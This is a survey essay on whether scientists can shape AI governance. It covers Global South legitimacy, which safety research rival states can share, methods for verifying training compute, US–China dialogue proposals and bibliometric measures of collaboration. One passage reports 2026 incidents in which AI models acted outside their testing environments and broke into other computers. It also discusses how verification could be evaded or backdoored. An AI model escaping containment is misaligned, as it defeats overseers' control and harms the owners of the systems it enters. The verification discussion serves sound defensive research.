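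The more serious complaint is about which problems get studied. The African Union's AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, emphasizes electronic waste, water use, unemployment and the erosion of indigenous knowledge. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that the main harms in the Global South come from AI systems already in use, and that the new AI governance institutions have no mandate to monitor them. It counts two Global South members among the eleven in the international network of AI safety institutes, and one of those is Singapore, which is richer than most of Europe. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) adds that rules developed elsewhere may come to govern African AI systems without reflecting African vulnerabilities. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that even research on bias in AI comes mainly from the United States and a few other Western countries.

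The safety community also has narrow intellectual roots. According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, it grew out of overlapping groups interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions). Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, replies that its members come from many countries and professions, which makes it hard to dismiss as a nationalist project. But the officials Frazier finds sharing its concerns are in the United States, Britain, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, Japan.

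### Hierarchical integration

Bringing more countries into the research network, though the natural remedy, may not be enough. In *Connected, but on whose terms?*, Steinert, Reyes-González and Tavares (2026) studied joint AI papers from 185 countries between 2015 and 2024, looking at each country's leading partners. The network grew and gained new centres. India rose sharply, Saudi Arabia entered the leading group and Singapore became a gateway for South-East Asia. But the new centres often concentrated activity within their own regions, and many countries still had few alternative partners and little continuity in their work.

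Hierarchical integration means that more countries join a common research system while the conditions for benefiting from it stay unequal. A small university might write ten papers a year with one laboratory in Singapore and look well connected on a map of co-authorship. But if the laboratory chose all the questions and supplied the computers, the university would have little say during the partnership and little left if it ended.

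Evidence from science as a whole suggests that this division of labour is common. Miao, Larivière and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Hierarchy in Contemporary International Collaboration*, examined three million papers with authors in more than one country. For a smaller set from the PLOS journals, they used authors' own statements of who did what to compare researchers on the same paper, allowing for gender and publication record. Researchers from scientifically developing countries had 37 per cent lower odds than those from advanced countries of contributing to the strategic tasks that set a study's direction. For researchers from countries with the least scientific capacity, the odds were 46 per cent lower. If a researcher from an advanced country had a 50 per cent chance of such a role, a comparable co-author from one of these countries would have about a 35 per cent chance.

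Even when researchers from the least advanced countries brought funding, they were less likely to be last author, usually the senior position, than unfunded colleagues from advanced countries. These results cover all sciences, and authorship may work differently in AI's conference papers, but they make it risky to treat a joint paper as a sign of equal influence.

### How defenders answer the legitimacy argument

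An international panel's membership doesn't have to match where research is done, because its organisers can choose members by region, as the UN has done for its new scientific panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The nominees gave advice, but independent experts had full discretion over the report's content.

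A panel also can't summarise studies that nobody has done, whoever its members are. A Kenyan member may want a chapter on how lending algorithms treat farmers but find almost no research on it. *Global AI Governance Must Start With Global AI Knowledge Creation*, an article in Envoy by Steinert and the same co-authors, therefore proposes shared data and computing, and a fund for projects led jointly by institutions at different levels of development.

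Defenders have a stronger case on questions of fact. Whether a model can help a novice make a virus doesn't depend on the tester's nationality, and a government in Lima can use a sound result from London. But Peruvians have as much right as anyone to an opinion on which dangers to test for, and on how much risk to accept in return for cheaper medicine or faster growth. The legitimacy argument is therefore a weak objection to shared evidence but a strong one to the idea that scientists could settle the rules.

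It is also hard to reconcile with the power argument. If a few firms in a few countries control frontier AI, an agreement among those countries could protect everyone else even if the others didn't sign it, at least until developers moved to a country with looser rules. Powerful states can also use the language of inclusion. Kratsios told the Delhi summit that a focus on speculative risks isolates developing countries, then offered them American technology.

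### What would refute the sceptics

The power argument may become impossible to test. Whenever a government follows scientific advice, a sceptic can say that the advice must have suited it. To avoid this, sceptics have to say beforehand what a government or company wants, and then see whether experts can get it to accept less than that.

The best counterexample would be a leading state that gave up something it had publicly valued, such as a military use of AI or an early release, after scientists from several countries advised it to. Records would need to show that the advice changed officials' minds, and no recent disaster or foreign threat should explain the decision just as well. The evidence would be stronger if a similar state without such advisers had refused. A company that delayed a profitable model because of an international panel's findings would count against the claim that firms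 decide alone. New declarations and institutes would count for much less, because governments can create them without giving anything up. Ball's case for starting with domestic rules would look weaker if two rival states agreed on a common inspection method before either had strong rules of its own.

To test the legitimacy argument, researchers can watch whether governments outside the rich countries use international assessments when they write their own laws, and whether scientists from those countries can change what the assessments cover. If the hierarchical integration argument is wrong, countries that entered the AI research network in the past decade should increasingly lead joint projects and choose among several partners, and their work should continue when a foreign partner leaves.

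## The case for cooperating only on selected safety problems

Sceptics and defenders of the scientists' project disagree about whether experts can change what governments want. A third group of writers mostly sets that question aside and asks which research two rivals could share without either regretting it. If such research exists, scientists can begin cooperating on it now, without first persuading governments to sign a treaty. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. An accident on either side would have endangered both, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing other secrets about the weapons.

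Bucknall and colleagues have developed this position in the most detail for AI safety research, which they define as technical work on making AI systems safer or governing them effectively. Universities already vet foreign partners, but few of the usual checks consider the technology itself, so a rival can still gain something valuable from a project that clears every sanctions list.

### Four risks

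Joint work risks advancing dangerous capabilities everywhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. Researchers use the method to make models less harmful, but it also makes them more useful, so a better version would probably improve everyone's products. A country in the lead may prefer to keep such gains to itself. If the new capability would be dangerous in anyone's hands, that may be a reason not to do the research even alone.

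Joint work can also help a rival more than oneself. The rival might make better use of the results, or gain know-how and computing resources that its partner supplied for the project. This can happen without any advance at the frontier, as when a tutorial on a technique that the leader has used for years helps the rival catch up. Conversely, a discovery that makes every model better at chemistry may leave the gap between them unchanged and still make the world more dangerous.

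Some projects would expose sensitive information about things other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's power grid or banks, researchers need to know where they are vulnerable, and few governments would share that information with a rival.

Finally, cooperation may give a partner the chance to do harm. A partner could insert a backdoor (a hidden flaw it can exploit later) into shared software, or use shared computers for its own projects.

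### The security case against joint research

Some people think these risks are reason enough to avoid all joint research with a rival. The argument is strongest for the country in the lead. Sheehan notes that technical research on frontier AI safety has deep roots in the United States and is newer in China, so a frank exchange of methods would probably help Chinese laboratories more, at least at first. It would also be odd for the United States to withhold advanced chips from China while sharing know-how that helps Chinese engineers do more with the chips they have.

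*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes how this caution now extends to the models themselves. After Anthropic's Mythos model found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, the company began helping other organisations use it for defence. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June 2026 the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards. The government later lifted the order for Fable but kept Mythos, the more capable model, restricted to approved American users.

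Not everyone who wants to preserve the American lead in AI opposes cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tighter export controls, has written that the US could tighten them and still work with China on AI safety. If so, much of the disagreement is about which topics to cooperate on, and a method for sorting topics by risk would be useful to both sides.

### Four areas of research

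Bucknall and colleagues apply the four risks to four areas where cooperation has started or has prominent advocates. Verification mechanisms are technical methods for checking another party's claims about its AI systems or computing hardware. Shared protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an "AI incident" or a standard for protecting a model's weights from theft. Infrastructure is the hardware and software that researchers use for safety work, from testing software to a jointly run computing cluster. Evaluations test what an AI system can do and how safely it behaves.

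The ratings in the table are theirs, with their reasons shortened.

| Area | Advancing dangerous capabilities everywhere | Helping a rival more than oneself | Exposing sensitive information | Giving a partner the chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal: the work mostly checks claims about a system and doesn't improve it | Minimal: partners can limit the checks to properties they both know about | Minimal to moderate: some methods require details of each side's hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
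| Shared protocols | Minimal: the work writes down existing knowledge | Minimal: partners can keep to what they both know | Minimal: partners can leave out security topics | Minimal: nobody handles AI systems, though states sometimes bend standards to their own interests |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help people who build more capable models | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use shared resources for its own ends, though its partners might notice | Moderate: partners may have to describe existing national infrastructure | Moderate: a partner could misuse the computers or insert a backdoor |
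| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: some tests include techniques for bringing out dangerous abilities | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the same techniques to get more from its own models | Moderate: tests involving weapons or cyberattacks require specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing may give a partner access to a model |

These ratings are judgements based on the nature of the work, and nobody has measured the risks. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to assess the benefits. They rate no area worse than moderate on any risk, and they say the ratings are no reason to avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations.

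Evaluations are difficult to share because finding out the most a model can do involves looking for ways to get its best performance. One such method, telling a language model to think step by step, made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now include the instruction in their products. A test that scores models on designing pathogens would also help someone trying to build a model that can do this track their progress. A test for biased or false answers carries much less risk. The choice of test may therefore matter more than whether a project counts as evaluation.

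Verification is easier to cooperate on than evaluation because it starts from a claim that somebody has already made. An evaluator might try to discover what data went into a model, whereas a verifier checks whether the developer trained the model on a data set the developer has named. Partners can agree beforehand how much a check may reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over one another's territory using certified sensors with a fixed resolution, so each side knew what the other could see. But mathematical methods for proving that a system meets a specification could reveal properties its developers didn't know about, and an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also learn how its owner guards it.

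Protocols look safer still, because writing them mostly means organising what everyone already knows. But neither side can do verification well alone, which is a reason to cooperate on it that the ratings don't capture. A country that designed an inspection device by itself would struggle to persuade its rival to install it. Bucknall and colleagues expect joint development to increase trust in the result. American and Soviet teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War.

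### Confirming how much computing a training run used

Suppose that two rival states agree to run a set of safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold the United States briefly used for reporting. An A100, an older NVIDIA chip, can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second in a number format common in AI work, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would take about a year to reach the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that the agreement would have to specify which types of chip to track.

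A company in one state might report that its latest training run used 8 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit, and the other state might want to check this without the company handing over the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes components that could be combined for this purpose. The company would first declare its large computing clusters and what it used each of them for. During training, it would save snapshots of the model's weights and record the data used between snapshots. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a verifier can then replay parts of the run to see whether the records are consistent.

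The company could give inspectors a hash of each of these records as it was made, so that they could detect any later rewriting. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but inspectors can't recover the file from the hash.

After the run, the inspectors would pick some intervals at random. The company would load the snapshots, data and code for those intervals into a trusted cluster, a small computing facility that both sides help to secure. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, which would repeat the training from one snapshot to the next, check that the result roughly matched, and count the operations. The company would control what information left the building and would need to release only the verdict.

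The inspectors can check a random sample of records instead of repeating the whole run. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks will find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If a tenth of the records were false, 30 checks would give a 96 per cent chance. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would give the same chance if only one record in a thousand were false, however many records there were. Their design hashes all the data entering and leaving a data centre, but the same arithmetic applies.

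A company could cheat by leaving part of its training out of the declaration, and replaying the declared work wouldn't reveal the omission. Inspectors therefore need an independent estimate of all the computation the cluster did. If its chips could have performed 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations over the period and the company has declared only a training run of 8 × 10²⁵, it has to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that the chips were idle for part of the time.

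Sensors outside the chips could help, but this part of the method is immature. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing an operator could hide. Recognising the type of work may be easier. In a single-chip test reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current during permitted work, then flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the readings taken during forbidden training. However, the monitor could fail without warning if the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were making the reference recording. Neither method would find an undeclared data centre. To find those, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory, protecting whistleblowers and using national intelligence agencies.

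Since each state would inspect the other, both would reveal much the same things: where their large clusters are, roughly how much computation the clusters did, and how their inspectors look for cheating. They would keep their model weights, data and code secret. In exchange for what they revealed, each would get a way to prove its own compliance and evidence that its rival was observing the limit. Baker and colleagues add that American chip companies might sell more if governments could check how buyers used chips and relied less on blanket bans.

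Researchers could reveal even less while developing the method by testing much of it on an openly released model. Baker and colleagues reported that most of the technical problems were receiving little or no attention in early 2025, and they expect that determined states could evade the technical methods until those problems get more attention.

### Guarding against a hidden flaw

A partner could build a flaw into the method that lets it cheat and still pass every inspection. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software openly and paying large rewards for finding weaknesses. A saboteur would then have to hide the flaw from both its partner and every security researcher seeking the rewards. Official certification is a poor substitute for this scrutiny. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security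 certification.

Hardware is harder to make trustworthy, because a partner can publish a sound design and then install something else. Baker and colleagues recommend giving both sides simple, identical devices, jointly overseeing their manufacture, physically scanning them, and having inspectors take apart a random sample. These precautions might not be enough against a state that can tamper with a chip during fabrication.

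Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem by designing a system in which no processor has to be trusted by both sides. The device that computes the hashes sends them to the inspectors through an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre, which has no processor to tamper with, gives the company a copy of the signal. The company can repeat the calculation and confirm that only the correct hashes are leaving. The system still depends on physical monitoring of the building, since a secret cable would defeat it.

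Openness also lets cheats learn what they have to evade. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some checks and keeping others confidential. That could deter cheating, but states are unlikely to let a rival install equipment they can't examine. The confidential checks would therefore probably have to take place outside the data centre.

### Objections

Sheehan thinks the decision to share a safety technique should depend on how much it improves safety relative to capability. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. Critics can argue that safety and capability research are too closely connected to separate, and Sheehan concedes that there is sometimes a fine line between working out how to test for an ability and how to build it. Where a technical exchange looks too risky, the two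 sides could discuss general approaches to testing.

This is a good answer to people who object to any gain for a rival, because an accident with a Chinese model could harm Americans too. But researchers usually can't quantify a technique's effects before developing it, and the two governments might weigh the same numbers differently. This objection applies less to methods for checking computing use than to methods for changing how a model behaves.

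Protocols have a different weakness. A state or company may take over the process that produces them. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to adopt international standards, so that countries don't use domestic ones to favour their own firms. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese companies and officials have pushed standards that suit them through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and that the trade rules then give China a justification for imposing those standards on foreign companies. But Bucknall and colleagues also say that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

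That record is reassuring for ordinary technical standards. A safety standard that determined which models a company could sell would be a more tempting target. A low security-risk rating also does not protect against a bad standard. One partial remedy is to write protocols that specify outcomes, such as protecting model weights from theft, and let each country choose how to achieve them.

The easiest topics to cooperate on may also matter least. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University produced a joint glossary of AI terms, which China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* counts among the research ties that survived while official cooperation broke down. A glossary helps negotiators avoid misunderstandings, but it doesn't make any model safer. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) searched for common ground more systematically in *Promising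 Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, comparing 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies. Among the risks, they found strong agreement only on unreliable systems and on users' lack of information about the systems they deal with, and moderate agreement on dangerous capabilities. They acknowledge that dialogue isn't necessarily most valuable where common ground exists. Their American evidence also relied heavily on a Biden executive order that the next administration revoked.

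Verification is the best reply to this objection, because it is fairly safe to share and could matter a great deal. Governments may refuse to limit their own AI development because they can't tell whether a rival would do the same. A reliable check would remove that reason for refusing, though not the others. Even a verified cap on training operations may not achieve policymakers' actual goal of preventing harmful capabilities, as Baker and colleagues warn. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that better algorithms let developers do more with less computing, and that developers can spread a large training run over many small sites. The partners would have to keep revising the threshold even if verification worked perfectly.

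### Proposals for the United States and China

In May 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, and several writers have proposed topics for it. Most go beyond the safest ones. MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and with errors that could seriously damage critical infrastructure. Officials and technical experts would compare ways to test for and reduce these dangers. Sheehan would add tests for models that try to escape human control. These topics are mostly evaluations, including some of the most sensitive kinds, so cooperating on them would be riskier but would address bigger dangers.

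The proposals from Sheehan and from MacCarthy and Schonander limit that risk mainly by keeping the exchange modest. Neither would make one country's safety measures a condition for the other's, and both would keep chip exports out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude access to American models. McGuire wants the dialogue to lead to some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities, which MacCarthy and Schonander think is too ambitious for now. Sheehan argues that China wouldn't do serious safety work as a grudging concession, and recommends walking away if Chinese officials only want looser controls. He admits that the modest approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

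Openly released models are another candidate for cooperation. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) recommends a working group that could eventually write standards for high-risk open models, because the topic is technically verifiable and in both countries' interests. Each country can already download and test the other's open models, so neither would have to grant access before joint work began. MacCarthy and Schonander support research on making such models more secure but warn against pressing China to restrict them. Almost all Chinese models are open, and Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to make its companies less competitive.

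Some Chinese scholars also want practical cooperation. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that it should exist alongside competition. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong calls on scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work together on verifiable safety, including independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets. Verification has also come up in Track II dialogues, where experts meet without officially representing their governments.

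Politics may rule out cooperation on some topics that are safe to share. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* reports that the United States has narrowed its work on standards and with AI safety institutes to cybersecurity and alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Joint tests for bias would reveal few secrets, but they have little support in Washington. Concern about losing control of AI is easier to find in both countries. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements of this concern from prominent experts on each side, although they looked specifically for people who acknowledged such risks.

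Accidents in 2026 suggest a more concrete topic for cooperation, which is how to contain a model during a dangerous test. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists incidents that summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the limits of their training or testing environments. The United States and China both have an interest in learning how to prevent this. A think-tank plan, IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposes consultation after incidents, handled by groups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity experts. The two countries would have to decide how much to disclose about each escape, because a full account would also explain how the model broke into other people's computers.

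## How international AI research is, by different measures

Whether scientific cooperation on AI can help with governance depends partly on how much cooperation there is. If researchers in the United States and China rarely worked together, they would be less likely to give their governments the same advice, and even a narrow joint programme on verification would have to begin with people who did not know each other. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, but fewer than expected given the size of their research systems. Published figures can therefore make the collaboration look large or small, depending on whether they adjust for size.

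### Six ways to count one paper

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2026) uses a hypothetical paper to explain how credit can be divided. The paper has four authors at American institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French institution. Six common measures would treat it as follows.

| Measure | Treatment of this paper |
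|---|---|
| Whole counting | One full paper for each of the three countries, and one international paper in each country's total |
| Fractional counting | Four-sixths of a paper for the United States, one-sixth for China and one-sixth for France |
| Last author's country | One paper for the country where the last author works, and nothing for the other two |
| Author pairs | Fifteen pairs: six within the United States, four American–Chinese, four American–French and one Chinese–French |
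| Citation flows | Nothing until another paper cites it, then a link from the citing country to the cited ones |
| Size-adjusted ties | One joint paper for each pair of countries, to be compared with the number expected from how much each country collaborates |

Counting author pairs gives more detail than whole counting. Nine of the fifteen pairs here (60 per cent) cross a border. If another American joined the team, the paper would still count as one international paper, but the share of cross-border pairs would fall to 52 per cent. However, large teams can dominate the totals. A paper with 50 authors in each of two countries has 2,500 cross-border pairs, as many as 2,500 papers each written by two people in different countries, although most of the hundred authors may never have spoken to most of the others.

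All these measures rely on the affiliations that authors list on their papers. A Chinese citizen at Stanford therefore counts as American, and a paper by a single author with posts in Beijing and Boston can count as international. Some listed affiliations are honorary or out of date.

### The share of papers with foreign co-authors

The most common measure is the percentage of a country's papers that have at least one author abroad. Boothby and Schneider calculated it for the US National Science Foundation in *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields*. Between 2017 and 2022, 61 per cent of British AI papers were international, compared with 40 per cent in Germany, 37 per cent in the United States, 25 per cent in Japan, 17 per cent in China and 10 per cent in India. In all six countries, AI was less international than science and engineering as a whole, although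 in the United States the difference was only two percentage points.

Researchers in a smaller country have fewer potential partners at home, so the British figure being three and a half times the Chinese one does not show that British researchers are that much more open to working with foreigners. If each American state counted as a country, the American figure would jump without anyone changing partners.

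Measured by number of papers, China had more international collaboration in AI than the United States in 2022, even though a smaller share of its papers were international. Chinese researchers contributed to 42,524 AI papers that year, of which 16 per cent were international, and American researchers contributed to 12,642, of which 39 per cent were. That is roughly 6,800 international papers for China and 4,900 for the United States.

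The percentage of papers with international co-authors can fall even as their number grows. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) reports that China's output across all fields rose from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, while papers without a foreign author rose from 464,000 to 1.08 million. By subtraction, international papers increased by nearly two-thirds, from about 140,000 to 230,000, but their share of Chinese output fell from 23 to 18 per cent. Faster growth in domestic papers probably also explains part of the recent fall in AI, where Boothby and Schneider found that China's international share rose from 7 per cent in 2009 to 23 per cent in 2015, then fell to 16 per cent in 2022.

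The result also depends heavily on which papers a study includes. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) covers papers from 41 conferences and 139 journals, and finds that nearly half were international in 2020. It leaves out AI research published elsewhere, which may be less international. Published percentages can also be ambiguous. The headline of Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) puts collaboration between institutions at about 60 per cent of AI papers and international collaboration at 29.9 per cent, without specifying whether the second figure is a percentage of all papers or of the collaborative ones. If it is a percentage of the collaborative ones, about 18 per cent of all papers are international.

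### Shares of output

Fractional counting measures how much research a country produces, although people sometimes cite it in arguments about cooperation. Hung applied it to OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, and found that China's share of the world's AI papers rose from 4.9 per cent in 2000 to 35.9 per cent in 2025. The American share fell from 27.6 to 12.0 per cent over the same period, and that of the 27 current members of the European Union fell from 29.5 to 12.4 per cent. The 2025 figures are provisional because papers from late in the year take time to reach the database. The total number of papers has grown enormously, so a falling share does not mean that American researchers are writing fewer.

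Fractional counting divides each paper equally among its authors, which avoids crediting the same work several times but doesn't account for what each author contributed. If an American researcher joins five colleagues in Shanghai and supplies the central idea, the United States gets one-sixth of the credit. A country whose researchers often join large foreign teams will therefore look less involved in the field than it is. Hung also suggests that the American share has fallen partly because researchers moved from universities to companies, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex.

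The choice of database can affect a country's share more than the counting method does. Boothby and Schneider, who counted whole papers in the commercial database Scopus, put India at 18 per cent of the world's AI papers in 2022. By Hung's fractional count of OpenAlex, India was still below 10 per cent in 2025. Dividing the credit for joint papers can't explain much of this gap, because only about a tenth of Indian AI papers have foreign co-authors. The databases must differ in which papers they contain or which they classify as AI. Comparing countries using figures from different studies is therefore unwise.

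### Citation flows

Citations are a weaker connection between researchers than joint papers. A researcher in Shenzhen can read an American paper, use its method and cite it without contacting its authors. For governance, a citation flow (the number of times one country's papers cite another's) is better evidence that researchers share methods and standards than that they know or trust one another.

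*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares international collaboration with international citation in 39.35 million papers from all sciences, published between 2000 and 2022. It estimates how much each pair of countries favours the other after allowing for the distance between cities and how much research each city produces. Distance discouraged international collaboration more in 2022 than in 2000, despite video calls and shared documents, but made almost no difference to international citations.

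Wu and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers cited American work much more readily than Americans cited Chinese work. After about 2010, other countries gradually came to favour China over the United States as a collaborator, but they continued to cite Chinese papers less than the model predicted. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a bias, though differences in language or paper quality might also contribute, since a statistical model can account for them only roughly. If the pattern holds in AI, American researchers may know less about Chinese work than Chinese researchers know about American work, which would make it harder to agree on evidence.

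Researchers may cite a paper to criticise it or to please a likely reviewer. In most countries they also tend to favour work from their own country, so a country that produces a third of the world's papers will receive many citations from its own researchers. Hung found that China produced about 48 per cent of high-impact AI papers in 2025, well above its share of all papers. Some of that lead may come from Chinese researchers citing one another.

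### Ties adjusted for size

Whether two countries collaborate a lot or a little depends on how much each collaborates overall. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) gives the example of France, whose researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians in 2021 and only 52 with Tunisians. The 52 papers made up almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 made up about 5 per cent of Italy's, so France was a more important partner for Tunisia than for Italy.

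A simplified example shows how the adjustment works. Suppose there are 1,000 international links in the world, each joining two countries. Country A takes part in 400 of them and country B in 300. The 1,000 links have 2,000 ends, of which B has 300. If researchers chose partners at random, each of A's 400 links would have a 300 in 2,000 chance of leading to B, so the expected number of joint links would be

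400 × 300 / 2,000 = 60.

Suppose that A and B actually have 45. The z-score expresses the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves a number from its expected value. For a simple count like this one, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected number, which is about 7.7, so

z = (45 − 60) / 7.7 ≈ −1.9.

A and B collaborate a quarter less than expected. Chance would produce a gap this large only occasionally.

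B may nevertheless be A's largest partner. Suppose a small country, C, has 50 links in total. The expected number between A and C is 400 × 50 / 2,000, or 10. If they have 20, they collaborate twice as much as expected, but A still has more than twice as many links with B as with C. The United States and China are like A and B. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, cites a database with 64,325 joint Chinese–American AI publications between 2010 and 2021, nearly three times as many as for the next pair, Britain and the United States. Both countries are so large that random mixing would produce even more joint publications.

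The raw number of ties is probably more important for Haas's theory of expert influence, which depends on some well-placed people in each capital knowing one another. The missing links matter more for finding out whether politics, distance or language keeps researchers apart.

The same joint papers can also be a larger share of one country's research than of the other's. A thousand of them would have been about 8 per cent of American AI papers in 2022 and little more than 2 per cent of Chinese ones. The trends can differ too. In the data that Zhou and colleagues used, which end in 2021, Americans wrote a growing share of their papers with Chinese partners, while the share of Chinese papers with American partners had declined slightly since 2017. An American could reasonably have thought the relationship was deepening while a Chinese colleague thought it was becoming less important.

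### Two poles and the countries between them

Gallo and colleagues used a more elaborate method than this example. Their random networks preserve, on average, each country's number of partner countries and its number of joint papers. The networks also exclude links between a country and itself, which the simple formula in effect allows. The researchers generated 500 networks for each year and used them to calculate the expected number of joint papers and the standard deviation.

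The analysis covered 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, along with about 1.2 million other papers that cited them. The United States and China had similar numbers of international collaborations. But over the last five years of the data, the United States had 46 significant partners, meaning countries with an average z-score above 2, spread across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had 17, mostly neighbours or countries with strong historical connections to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam.

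A z-score of 2 is harder to reach here than in the simplified example. Under the formula, when two countries are expected to write many papers together, the standard deviation is roughly as large as the expected number. Such a pair would need about three times the expected number of joint papers to count as significant, and would score only about −1 if it wrote none. Two large research countries will therefore rarely reach the threshold with each other. This may help explain why Britain, France, Germany and Italy have significant ties with smaller European neighbours but not with one another. It also makes the absence of a significant tie between the United States and China less striking.

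The change over time is better evidence that the two countries have drifted apart. Their joint papers increased steadily from the 1990s, and since 2008 they have written more together than any other pair of countries. But the expected number was larger and rose faster, so the gap between the actual and expected numbers widened between 2000 and 2021. The gap also widened for citations between the two countries. Gallo and colleagues made the comparison in two other ways and again found the countries moving apart.

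This does not show why the divergence happened. The random networks do not account for distance or language, which would keep American and Chinese researchers apart even if their governments were friendly. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues allowed for it and still found little preference for American–Chinese collaboration in science generally, and less after 2015. Another likely cause is that Chinese researchers found more good partners at home as their universities improved. Political hostility may have contributed later, but the divergence began in the 2000s, well before the worst of the recent tension.

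Gallo and colleagues also examined how the 30 countries with the most AI papers changed their relations with the United States and China. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and further from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel strengthened their ties with both. A larger group, including Brazil, Russia and Spain, moved closer to China but showed no clear trend with the United States.

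These groups are based on the direction of change, so they give little indication of how close the countries ended up. India's tie with the United States weakened a good deal but was still significant at the end of the period. Some countries also change groups depending on the method used. Under one of the alternative methods, Australia joins the countries moving towards both poles.

Gallo and colleagues hope that the countries tied to both poles can act as bridges and make AI regulation less likely to split into rival systems. That is plausible, but a map of countries can't show whether the same people have both ties. One laboratory in Paris might work with Stanford and another with Tsinghua University in Beijing, and their researchers might seldom talk to each other. Anyone who wanted to use these ties for diplomacy would have to find individual researchers with trusted colleagues on both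 sides.

### Joint papers since 2021

The collaboration data in Gallo and colleagues' 2026 paper end in 2021, so the paper can't show how the American chip controls of October 2022 or the release of ChatGPT that November affected joint research.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million publications up to 2025 from the Web of Science, another commercial database. They divide the period into four phases. Western countries led a network with one centre until 2009, and China rose to form a second centre between 2010 and 2016. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021 despite growing political strain. From 2022 the network began to split, which they call "strategic bifurcation". They find that China now dominates in volume, while the United States keeps more influence over the network's structure.

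They place the peak of collaboration in years when Gallo and colleagues found the United States and China drifting apart. The two findings may be compatible, because the number of joint papers can reach a record while falling further below the number expected from the countries' growth. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found that joint American–Chinese AI papers increased by about 3 per cent from 2020 to 2021, more slowly than before. But a Japanese government study found that the two countries' joint papers across all sciences fell by 5 per cent in 2021.

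The magazine WIRED found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of the most prestigious AI conferences, had authors in both the United States and China, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The increase of seven papers could easily be chance. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent because the total number of papers grew faster than the number of joint ones.

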